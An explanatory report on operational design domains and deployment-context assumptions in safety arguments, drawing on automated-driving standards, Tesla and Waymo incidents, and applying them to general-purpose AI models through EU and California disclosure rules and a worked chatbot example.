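# Operational Design Domains and Deployment-Context Assumptions in AI Safety Arguments

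## What an operational design domain is and why safety arguments need one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate. The term comes from automated driving, where engineers use it to specify the roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day that a vehicle can handle without a human driver. Nobody can test a vehicle under every condition it could meet, so the evidence for its safety covers only some conditions, and the developer uses the ODD to state which ones. Developers of large language models face the same problem, since people use these models for almost anything, but these developers often don't state which conditions their evidence covers.

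The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that also defines six levels of driving automation. An ODD includes limits on place, weather and time of day, plus any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises the system throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

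A buyer or regulator can learn little from the level alone. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, even though its level is lower. SAE International therefore considers a description of a driving feature accurate only if it gives both the level and the ODD.

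### One ODD in detail

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, has an ODD short enough to give almost in full. In June 2023, the California DMV (2023) allowed the company to offer it on designated highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain, heavy fog and any other weather found to impair the system.

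A feature works as designed only when all of these conditions hold. Driving at 45 miles per hour on a dry, sunny highway is therefore outside Drive Pilot's ODD, and so is driving at 30 miles per hour on the same highway after sunset.

A narrow ODD makes a safety claim easier to support, but it also makes the product harder to sell. Drive Pilot was most useful in traffic jams. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz's technology chief conceded that its practical value had been limited, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The S-Class that the company launched in January 2026 no longer offers it. However, SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set a narrower ODD than the technology requires, for reasons of revenue or risk management. An ODD is therefore a decision based only partly on what the system can do.

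To make ODDs comparable between companies, the international standards body ISO published a common way of sorting the conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, has three top-level categories:

- **Scenery elements** are fixed in place: roads, junctions, lane markings, traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships still counts, because its location stays the same. Drive Pilot's restriction to highways belongs here, as does the exclusion of construction zones.
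- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles, lighting and (less obviously) connectivity. Daylight, rain and fog go here.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, which means other traffic and also the vehicle itself. The 40 mph limit is one of these.

Two of ISO's rules matter well beyond driving. The first is that boundaries must be objective, so a developer whose system works only in light rain should write "below 2.5 mm per hour" instead of "light rain". The second is that a broad term includes everything under it, so a developer who lists "rainfall" without a qualifier also claims that the system can handle cloudbursts. Because vague terms enlarge the claim, developers have a reason to be precise.

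Conditions can also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

### The place where the system will actually work

The ODD is a property of the system. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in the place where someone intends to use the system, and these may exceed the ODD. For example, a commuter driving home on a Los Angeles highway at six o'clock in December drives in the dark, possibly in rain, and in traffic that moves at 60 miles per hour on a good day. These three conditions are part of the target domain but fall outside Drive Pilot's ODD.

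ISO is a little inconsistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is normally larger. It says in one passage that the target domain is often larger, and in another that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. The first is best read as a description of what happens and the second as a requirement. Where the target domain is larger, the developer needs further measures to deal with the difference, and ISO accepts that in practice no written ODD will cover everything that occurs in a real place.

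### Where context sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing each adopted it after a disaster. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. Habli and colleagues also record the main complaint against the method, which is that there is little robust evidence that it makes anything safer, and industries adopt it because it looks sensible.

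*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case: a claim, which is either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and an argument that connects the two. Context qualifies the claim. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing these arguments as diagrams, has separate symbols for context and assumptions. Its reference text is SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). In this notation, an assumption is a claim that the author has marked "assumed" and offers no support for.

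A context assumption is a statement about users, inputs, setting or safeguards that must be true for a safety claim to hold. "The car can stop within 50 metres" may be true on dry asphalt and false on ice, even if the car, software and test report are the same. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* (University of York) gives road surface and low sun shining into a camera as two reasons why a vehicle's safe conditions have limits. If the developer leaves such a condition out of the ODD, the safety work may never consider it, and the hazard may be discovered only once the car is on the road.

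*Assured Autonomy* (2020) concludes that an assurance argument should state what it guarantees, what it does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to changes in context.

Practice lags behind this, even in the car industry. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and at the suppliers that build sensor systems for them. All 13 accepted the SAE definition of an ODD, and all complained that there was no standard format for writing one (ISO 34503 came out the following year). Assumptions about context often went undocumented. One interviewee derived the ODD from the intended use, while another started with an ODD and worked out which uses fitted it. The interviews show that people in a field can agree on a definition without sharing a method, but 13 interviews centred on one supplier can't show how common these problems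 are across the industry.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft also required manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

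### What an argument based on an ODD has to show

Writing down the conditions doesn't make anything safe. Hawkins sets out three things that the developer must then demonstrate:

1. The system operates safely inside the defined conditions.
2. The system detects when those conditions no longer hold.
3. When they no longer hold, the system reaches a safe state.

A domain exit occurs when actual conditions move outside those the system was designed and assessed for. The fallback is what the system or its operator does next to keep risk low. For a car, the fallback may be handing control to a human driver, or it may end in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop such as one on the road shoulder. Not every lapse in those conditions counts as an exit. A system that needs visible lane lines can follow the car in front where the lines are faded for a short stretch, and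 would ask the driver to take over only if the lines stayed hidden.

A little arithmetic explains why the first demonstration isn't enough. Let $q$ be the share of operating time spent outside the domain, and $d$ the share of that time in which the system has detected the exit and reached a safe state. Write $r_{in}$ for the rate of harm inside the domain, $r_{out}$ for the rate outside it when the system carries on regardless, and $r_{safe}$ for the rate in the safe state. The overall rate of harm is

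$$R = (1-q)\,r_{in} + q\,\big[d\,r_{safe} + (1-d)\,r_{out}\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm occurs once per million hours inside the domain and once per thousand hours outside it, and that the safe state is harmless. The system spends 1% of its time outside the domain and is in the safe state for 90% of that. It therefore spends 0.1% of its total time outside the domain and not in the safe state, which adds one harm per million hours of operation, about as much as all the driving inside the domain. The true rate is about double the rate measured in tests, even though the test results were correct.

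If the developer can't make the first demonstration, Hawkins suggests restricting the conditions further until it becomes possible. This is legitimate, but a smaller domain usually means a larger $q$, so the safety argument depends more on detection and fallback.

The discussion below covers the same three parts: what developers can claim and test inside a stated context, how they detect use outside it, and what happens then. Developers who widen the context have to demonstrate all three again for the new conditions.

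### Why general-purpose models are harder

The ODD concept is already used beyond road vehicles. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats it as central to safety-critical AI more generally, including in aviation, but acknowledges that ODDs remain difficult to define. These systems are still each designed for a single task.

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks and is built into many products. Habli and colleagues emphasise that its makers create it without explicitly considering the final system that will contain it. One model may answer questions in a chat app, summarise patient records and write code for a bank, so it has many target domains, most of which its maker may never see. Safety cases for the most capable of these models have mostly left out the deployment setting and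 focused on whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It is sensible to settle that question before release, but the answer doesn't establish that a given product is safe for the people who use it.

Adding the setting back in is difficult, mainly because the conditions that matter most for a language model are who is asking, for what purpose and in what language. Instruments can measure rain, speed and daylight. But a nurse and a person in crisis can type the same question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and a reader can't tell from the words alone which of them typed it. This makes ISO's rule about objective boundaries hard to satisfy. ISO 34503 also keeps the role of the human driver out of the ODD, which is workable for a car but less so for a chatbot, because the user is most of a chatbot's environment.

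An ODD depends on what a system is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies the ODD to agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from doing so at certain hours by hospital policy. Crossing during those hours would void the safety guarantees, just as exceeding a mechanical limit would.

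Product labels don't determine the boundary either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by the range of tasks they support. It classifies Claude Code, a command-line tool, as general-purpose because the tool can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

The system itself also changes. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, that its behaviour depends heavily on prompts and connected tools, and that a supplier may update it without the product's owner having any say. Even for cars, *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) argued that no one can validate a system once and for all in an unstructured environment that keeps changing. A model whose users keep inventing new tasks for it seems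 a more extreme case of this problem.

SAE International defines Level 5 by the conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in the vehicle's region of the world. It is hard to treat a general-purpose model as the equivalent of Level 5, with no ODD to write down, because it is hard to say who the corresponding person would be for a system that gives medical, legal and programming help in dozens of languages. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

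The safe state is also less obvious for a chatbot than for a car. A car that has left its domain can usually pull over, which is a reasonable outcome for most passengers. A chatbot can refuse to answer or refer the user to a professional, but if the user has no other source of help, that may be more dangerous than answering.

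## How driving systems stay within their domain, and how this has failed

A developer needs evidence that an automated vehicle will detect when it has left its ODD and then stop without creating a new danger. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) works through such a safety argument for automated trucks that travel between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD permits motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall.

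The overall claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this ODD. Loba and colleagues take it for granted that exits will happen, because nobody can specify everything about an open road in advance. Suppose that snow begins to fall halfway through a trip and gets heavier. The truck then has to:

1. Measure each condition in the ODD, which here means the type of road and the amount of snow.
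2. Compare the measured values with the permitted ones. The motorway is fine, but the snow isn't.
3. Classify the mismatch as an ODD exit.
4. Carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a minimal risk condition such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

Loba and colleagues started from a general template for arguments of this kind. It had claims about measurement and about comparison and classification, but no claim that a classified exit triggers the manoeuvre. They added that claim for the trucks, and they take its absence as a sign that the template itself needs correcting. The claim is easy to leave out because a developer who has built a good detector may assume that the manoeuvre will follow.

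### Snow that the truck does not recognise

The sequence can also fail at the start. If the truck's sensors register heavy snow as light snow, the truck will keep driving in weather it can't handle, because all its measurements are within permitted limits.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If each probability below assumes that the previous steps worked, the chance that an exit ends in a minimal risk condition is

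$$P = p_{measure} \times p_{classify} \times p_{trigger} \times p_{complete}$$

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, $P$ is about 0.91. More than half of the failures come from snow that the truck never recognised.

Loba and colleagues suggest two figures that a developer could track once the trucks are in service. One is the false negative rate for snowfall, or how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow, and the other is the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a minimal risk condition. In the example above, the second figure would be a reassuring 98%, but it would leave out trucks that miss the snow, because they trigger no manoeuvre. The false negative rate is more informative here but harder to obtain, because it requires another source, such as a weather station, to establish that heavy snow was falling.

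If the false negative rate is too high, the developer may need to change the sensors or narrow the ODD. The argument for the trucks is only an illustration, and Loba and colleagues report no test results for it. It is useful mainly as a list of what a developer would have to prove.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

A vehicle that has come to a stable stop in a "minimal risk condition" may, despite the name, still pose more risk than society would accept, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers studied a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback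 can be unsafe. In their view, a manoeuvre that ignores the vehicle's surroundings shouldn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The vehicle performs the manoeuvre after an ODD exit, so it may be relying on a driving system in conditions the system wasn't designed for. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car safely. The automated system may not be able to either, because the car is already outside its ODD.

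Their solution is to limit the domain to conditions in which the fallback works. They would permit remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the vehicle to an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. The same reasoning seems to apply to the trucks. If a truck needs to steer onto the hard shoulder in snow, the developer should set the snowfall limit well below the point where it can no longer steer reliably.

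### Tesla stated a domain but did not enforce it

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, at 74 miles per hour. The truck was turning left across the highway. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that steer the car within its lane and control its speed. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times.

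*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes a crash at Williston involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla had advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses. The highway at Williston was not limited-access, and Autopilot couldn't reliably detect crossing traffic. The software restricted Autopilot according to seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not road type, although the car had satellite positioning and road data from which it could work out the road type.

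The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by allowing the driver to stop paying attention for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. It recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that limit use to the conditions the systems were designed for.

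Five manufacturers told NTSB what they were doing about this. Tesla didn't respond to the recommendation, but it gave its view during the investigation of a later crash in Mountain View, California. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Tesla held that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." It said Autopilot was safe on undivided roads too, as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

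This argument has some merit, because a person who is watching the road can see a crossing truck, and SAE International's definition of Level 2 relies on that person. But the safety claim then depends on the context assumption that the driver is attentive, and the evidence from Williston counts against it. Autopilot was in control for 37 minutes of the final trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. NTSB considers hands on the wheel a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road, but the driver also made no recorded attempt to brake or steer before the impact.

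In another fatal crash, in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. More than 34 roads and private driveways joined the highway in the surrounding five miles. The NTSB judged the location clearly outside Autopilot's ODD and marked Tesla's response to the agency's recommendation "unacceptable".

NTSB had also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers enforce their ODDs. NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter that June. It argued that:

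- An ODD has many dimensions, including speed, weather, lighting and traffic, and Level 2 systems differ widely in how they deal with them.
- Manufacturers can change a system after sale through software updates.
- Federal vehicle standards have to be objective and practicable, and a single standard for all these systems might be impossible to write.
- If a system works only on mapped roads, NHTSA can't safely test its other limits on a closed track.

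These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover every condition, but weaker reasons not to enforce a limit on road type, because the car could already identify the road. Such a limit would have kept Autopilot off at both Florida sites. NHTSA's point about test tracks does apply to it. A special test mode might solve that problem, but NHTSA would then be testing something slightly different from what people drive.

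Enforcing the road type wouldn't always have been enough. The Mountain View crash happened on a stretch of multi-lane highway with faded lane markings, where Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. To keep Autopilot off there, the software would have had to judge the quality of the markings, which is much harder to measure than the type of road.

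### Waymo's cars detected floodwater and kept going

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so it can't rely on a driver to notice when conditions become unsuitable. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that the water swept a car into a creek in San Antonio that month.

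Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, saying that on faster roads a car might "slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. In the terms of the truck example, measurement worked but the response failed. This is the link Loba and colleagues found missing from their template.

This may not have been an ODD exit, because the recall report doesn't state whether Waymo's ODD excluded flooded roads before the accident. If it did, the car left its ODD and failed to respond. Otherwise, the car mishandled a hazard inside its ODD, which Waymo had defined too broadly. The remedy gives some support to the second reading, since Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a high risk of flooding.

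Waymo made that change on the day of the accident, through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, while it developed a permanent fix. Hawkins recommends this response when a developer can't show that a system is safe throughout its domain. But it required Waymo to know where flooding was likely before a car got there.

On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. Waymo planned its operations using National Weather Service flood alerts as a proxy for water on the road, but *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* (Transport Topics) reports that the car reached the water before the agency had issued any alert. Waymo suspended service in several cities. Two days after the flood, it was still working on software updates for flooded roads (Claims Journal, 2026). It resumed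 service in Atlanta later that month.

The narrower domain probably reduced the number of cars that met floodwater, although Waymo's filing gives no figures. It was not a substitute for a car that stops when it detects the water. Waymo also issued recalls in 2026 for similar problems with freeway construction zones and, in November, with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

### Conditions that nobody thought to list

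So far, a person could have named each dangerous condition, such as crossing traffic, snow or floodwater. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that engineers can't assume this for systems based on machine learning. Engineers write an ODD in terms that make sense to people, such as road layout and weather. But a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may not correspond to anything on the engineers' list.

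Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. No ODD standard lists murals along the route as a condition to check. A car using this model could therefore find every listed condition within limits and still misidentify what is in front of it. Better sensors for the listed conditions would not prevent this error, whereas better snow sensors would help the truck.

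Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain will impair a network just because they impair people. A human-written ODD may therefore exclude conditions the system could handle and admit others it can't.

They see limited value in simply making the ODD more detailed or collecting more training data, which may fill a few gaps but may also give the developer false confidence. They propose that engineers start with a human-written domain, examine the trained model to find where it actually works, and use the differences between the two to revise the safety analysis and build better detectors. They would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and the engineers had no better way to handle it, partly because retraining can shift the model's real domain and undo the analysis.

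This is a position paper, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the proposal is. It requires translating the model's internal representation into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and the paper gives no method for this. Their most serious example also fits the argument imperfectly. In 2018 an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. A human-written description can easily include a pedestrian with a bicycle, so more conventional testing might have exposed that weakness. The mural is a better example. One possible response is to use monitors that check whether an input resembles the training data, since they don't need a list of named conditions.

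### The UN regulation of June 2026

Regulators increasingly expect manufacturers to make these safety arguments before a vehicle goes on the road. Loba and colleagues note that a manufacturer already needs a safety argument to get an automated vehicle approved under international rules. The UN regulation adopted on 24 June 2026 takes the same approach to driverless systems, but it does not cover Level 2 features such as Autopilot.

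The draft regulation required a written ODD, which is easier to produce than a convincing safety case. Tesla had told drivers where to use Autopilot well before the Williston crash, but the system still operated elsewhere. Much will depend on whether approval authorities ask for evidence at every step from measurement to safe stop, and whether they ask how the manufacturer would discover a missing condition before they accept its list as complete.

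## Writing down the intended context of a general-purpose model

Car makers can start an ODD from ISO's list of road, weather and traffic conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose model first has to decide what belongs on such a list. Each entry then needs a limit that other people can check, so that they can tell when the safety argument no longer applies.

The developer also has to decide how to treat conditions that aren't on the list. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) calls an ODD restrictive if it includes only what the developer has listed, and permissive if it includes everything the developer hasn't excluded. A list of prohibited uses, like those in many AI companies' usage policies, is permissive. Such a list works well enough as a rule for customers, but it is a very ambitious context for a safety claim, because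 the claim then covers every use the company didn't anticipate.

Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive definition for vehicles and wrote it as computer code. Their template rejects invalid values, such as a lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. Some settings have default values, but the side of the road that traffic drives on does not, so an engineer must choose one to produce a valid ODD. A template for chatbots could likewise have no default for the minimum age of users, so a company that had never discussed the question would have to set one.

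### Khlaaf's five categories

Heidy Khlaaf proposed a list of conditions for AI systems of every kind in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote at the security firm Trail of Bits in 2023 and posted again in 2026. Her complaint was that most audits of algorithms examined a system's general properties without considering where it would operate. For general-purpose models, she argued, this made risk assessment intractable, because there were too many possible applications. Her list has five categories:

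- The application or domain, with 17 examples that include health, law, finance and education.
- Users and agents. These include end users, people whose data the system processes, workers who label training data, and nine different roles for a "human in the loop".
- The vector, or the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the model itself or the user interface.
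- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and race.
- Assets that the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power and money.

An assessor picks one application and works through the categories, looking for hazards that arise from combinations of them. Each hazard gets a row in a table, with a column for each category and others for the triggering event and possible effects. One of Khlaaf's rows describes a skin cancer image classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The trigger is the classifier's use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers. In the category columns, the domain is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race.

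The assessor then scores each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The skin cancer hazard gets 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor chooses mitigations and scores the hazard again, repeating both steps until no undesirable risk remains.

Another row concerns data labellers who suffer mental distress from exposure to hateful material at work. A description of the product's customers would leave them out, which is a good reason to have a separate category for everyone involved.

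Khlaaf wants one risk assessment per application because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and nobody certifies "generic" vehicles for every domain. On this view, developers can assess a model for one task without first working out how to evaluate it on all conceivable tasks.

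The scores are weaker than they look, because Khlaaf leaves the estimation of frequency to future research and the B in 2B is therefore a judgement. She argues that the designers of a machine-learning model determine how it learns but not what it learns. The table can also become very large. Her lists of 16 roles, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset make 2,128 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers any vectors. She says assessors must consider every category even where they see no risk, but doesn't explain how to do this in a reasonable amount of time.

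A more basic limitation is that the categories name topics without setting limits. An assessor who sees "Age" may think about children, but the developer still has to write "adults only" and find a way to check it. Language appears only as a protected characteristic, although a developer who has tested a model in three languages also needs to list those languages as a condition. The taxonomy seems better suited to finding hazards than to defining the limits of a safety claim.

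### Model cards and context briefs

Developers already publish some context in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. These usually have one field for intended use and another for out-of-scope use. The out-of-scope field is ambiguous because it can contain both uses the developer forbids and uses the developer hasn't assessed.

Meta's card for Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, is an example of the latter. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' terms, the card's evaluated scope excludes prompts with more than five images and languages beyond the 12 that Meta supports. Developers can still use the model in these ways, but they take full responsibility for safety. The original clause, part of which ConductAtlas reproduces, allows them to fine-tune the model for further languages under certain conditions.

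These are good limits by ISO's standard, because anyone can count images and ordinary software can usually identify a language. But a homework helper and a hospital triage tool could both stay within 12 languages and five images.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary framework from Partnership on AI, recommends that model providers test foreseeable unintended uses as well as intended ones, and give developers who build on the model a description of its suggested uses and limitations. It also recommends that providers revisit their governance after a significant update, such as one that adds video or connects the model to a live database. Otherwise, the model may keep a description that no longer fits it.

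However, model providers can't know how each customer works. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) advises organisations that are considering an AI tool to interview the people involved, study their own documents and procedures, and write a "Context Brief" before they choose any tests. The brief covers who is involved, where decisions are made, what constraints people work under, how the tool could lead to particular outcomes, and what remains uncertain.

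Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants to use AI in hiring controllers, a safety-critical job. The software ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. The intended use is narrow: ranking before interviews, and support for the HR staff who screen applications. A model card could describe this use accurately and still omit most of what Holmes and colleagues put in the brief:

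- HR staff are short of time and tend to trust the top-ranked candidates by default.
- The chatbot's summary may shape a screener's view of a candidate.
- The ranking criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption on the railway.
- Nobody knows how often staff override the ranking, or whether the system records it when they do.

The first and last of these items are directly relevant if the safety argument relies on staff to catch bad rankings. Staff who accept the ranking by default provide little protection, whatever the intended-use field contains. Tests of the model alone can't measure whether staff do this, so Holmes and colleagues would have someone observe them at work.

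The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real deployments. They acknowledge that many organisations lack the necessary skills, and that the internal documents the method relies on are often incomplete or out of date. The method also doesn't scale well for a model provider with thousands of customers. It might be more realistic for the provider to publish its assumptions of use, meaning the conditions customers must meet for its safety claims to hold, and for each customer to check them against its own brief.

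### What the law requires developers to state

The EU's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the ODD called the "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as the use that the provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements help determine it. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Tesla drivers who turned on Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic would fit this description.

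A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it counts as high-risk, and a later change to that purpose can amount to a "substantial modification". Providers therefore have an incentive to describe the purpose narrowly. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines mean that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, and that it has to describe the intended use across all the relevant materials. Freshfields considers this particularly important for general-purpose AI.

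The concept comes from product safety law, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) describes it as an awkward fit for products such as ChatGPT that lack a single aim. It applies to AI systems, whereas the Act defines general-purpose models separately, by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Providers of these models have other disclosure duties, and the EU's Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to comply. All signatories document their models, and they can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* to do so. Those with the most advanced models also write a Model Report under the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

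California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report, with contents listed in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). The three documents compare as follows:

| | SB 53 transparency report | EU documentation form | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Supported languages | Only as a feature of the training data | No specific entry |
| Types of input | No | Yes, with maximum sizes | No specific entry |
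| Types of output | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes | No specific entry |
| Uses | Intended uses | Intended uses or prohibited uses | Past and expected uses |
| Restrictions | Those that apply generally | Usage policy, if there is one | Topics the model should refuse |
| Products that may contain the model | No | Suitable or unsuitable types | Assumptions about integration |
| Conditions that would undermine the safety argument | No | No | Yes |
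| Main readers | The public | Customers who build on the model; regulators on request | The EU's AI Office |

None of the three has a separate entry for who the users are, which is a serious omission for a chatbot.

The form also lets providers describe either the uses they intend or the uses they prohibit, and enter "N/A" if the model's licence is incompatible with both, so a provider can complete it without naming any intended use. The recommended length for this entry is 200 words. The form covers language only in the description of the training data, which is for regulators and not for customers. A company that builds a Polish-language product on the model would have to ask the provider how well the model handles Polish. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the provider should normally answer within 14 days if the company needs the information to understand the model's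 capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act.

SB 53 has the advantage of making the report public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that similar disclosures in the EU go to regulators. A developer must publish the report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a system card with the same information is enough. However, the statute doesn't require test results for each supported language or intended use, so a developer could list 40 languages after running all its safety tests in English. Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to connect these to the intended uses they list.

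The Model Report is the closest equivalent to the context in a safety case. In it, the provider has to justify why the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms specific to the most capable models) are acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if new tools or a change in how people use the model seriously undermines the justification. The European Commission text also requires an update at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions.

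This could work well because the provider has to think about failure before release. But it covers only systemic risks, so it may be little help to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will give one patient the wrong dose. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A hospital that builds on the model may therefore never see the conditions the provider's argument depends on.

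Llama 4 came out before these disclosure rules took effect, but its card would meet parts of them. Its list of 12 languages covers SB 53's requirement to disclose supported languages, and its five-image limit is the sort of maximum that the EU form requires. To show what would undermine an argument about serious misuse, Meta would need to add other kinds of conditions, such as which safeguards it assumes remain in place after customers modify the weights.

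### A worked example

Suppose a company describes its chatbot as "a helpful assistant for everyday tasks" and wants to argue that it is safe. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for intended uses, so the phrase might be enough for a transparency report, but it isn't much use in a safety argument.

"Helpful" describes what the product should do, which Khlaaf calls a system requirement. A safety requirement describes a harm that the system must not cause while doing it. In her driving example, the system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. For the assistant, the system requirement might be to explain medicines clearly, and the safety requirement might be never to calculate a dose for a particular person.

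"Everyday tasks" is even less precise. Working out a feverish toddler's paracetamol dose is an everyday task for a parent, so under ISO's rule about broad terms, the company would be claiming that its assistant can do this safely.

The company could replace the phrase with a restrictive list. The limits below are invented, and a real company would set them according to its own test results.

| Condition | Limit | Sign that the condition has failed |
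|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults managing their own affairs | An age check fails, or the user mentions being under 18 |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Software identifies another language in two messages in a row |
| Inputs | Up to 5,000 words of text and three photos | The log shows a longer text, a fourth photo or another file type |
| Tools | Web search, and calendar entries that the user confirms | The log shows another tool or an unconfirmed entry |
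| Sectors | Household, travel and personal paperwork, plus general facts about health, law and money | In a random sample, more than 1 conversation in 200 contains advice on someone's own treatment, legal case or investments |
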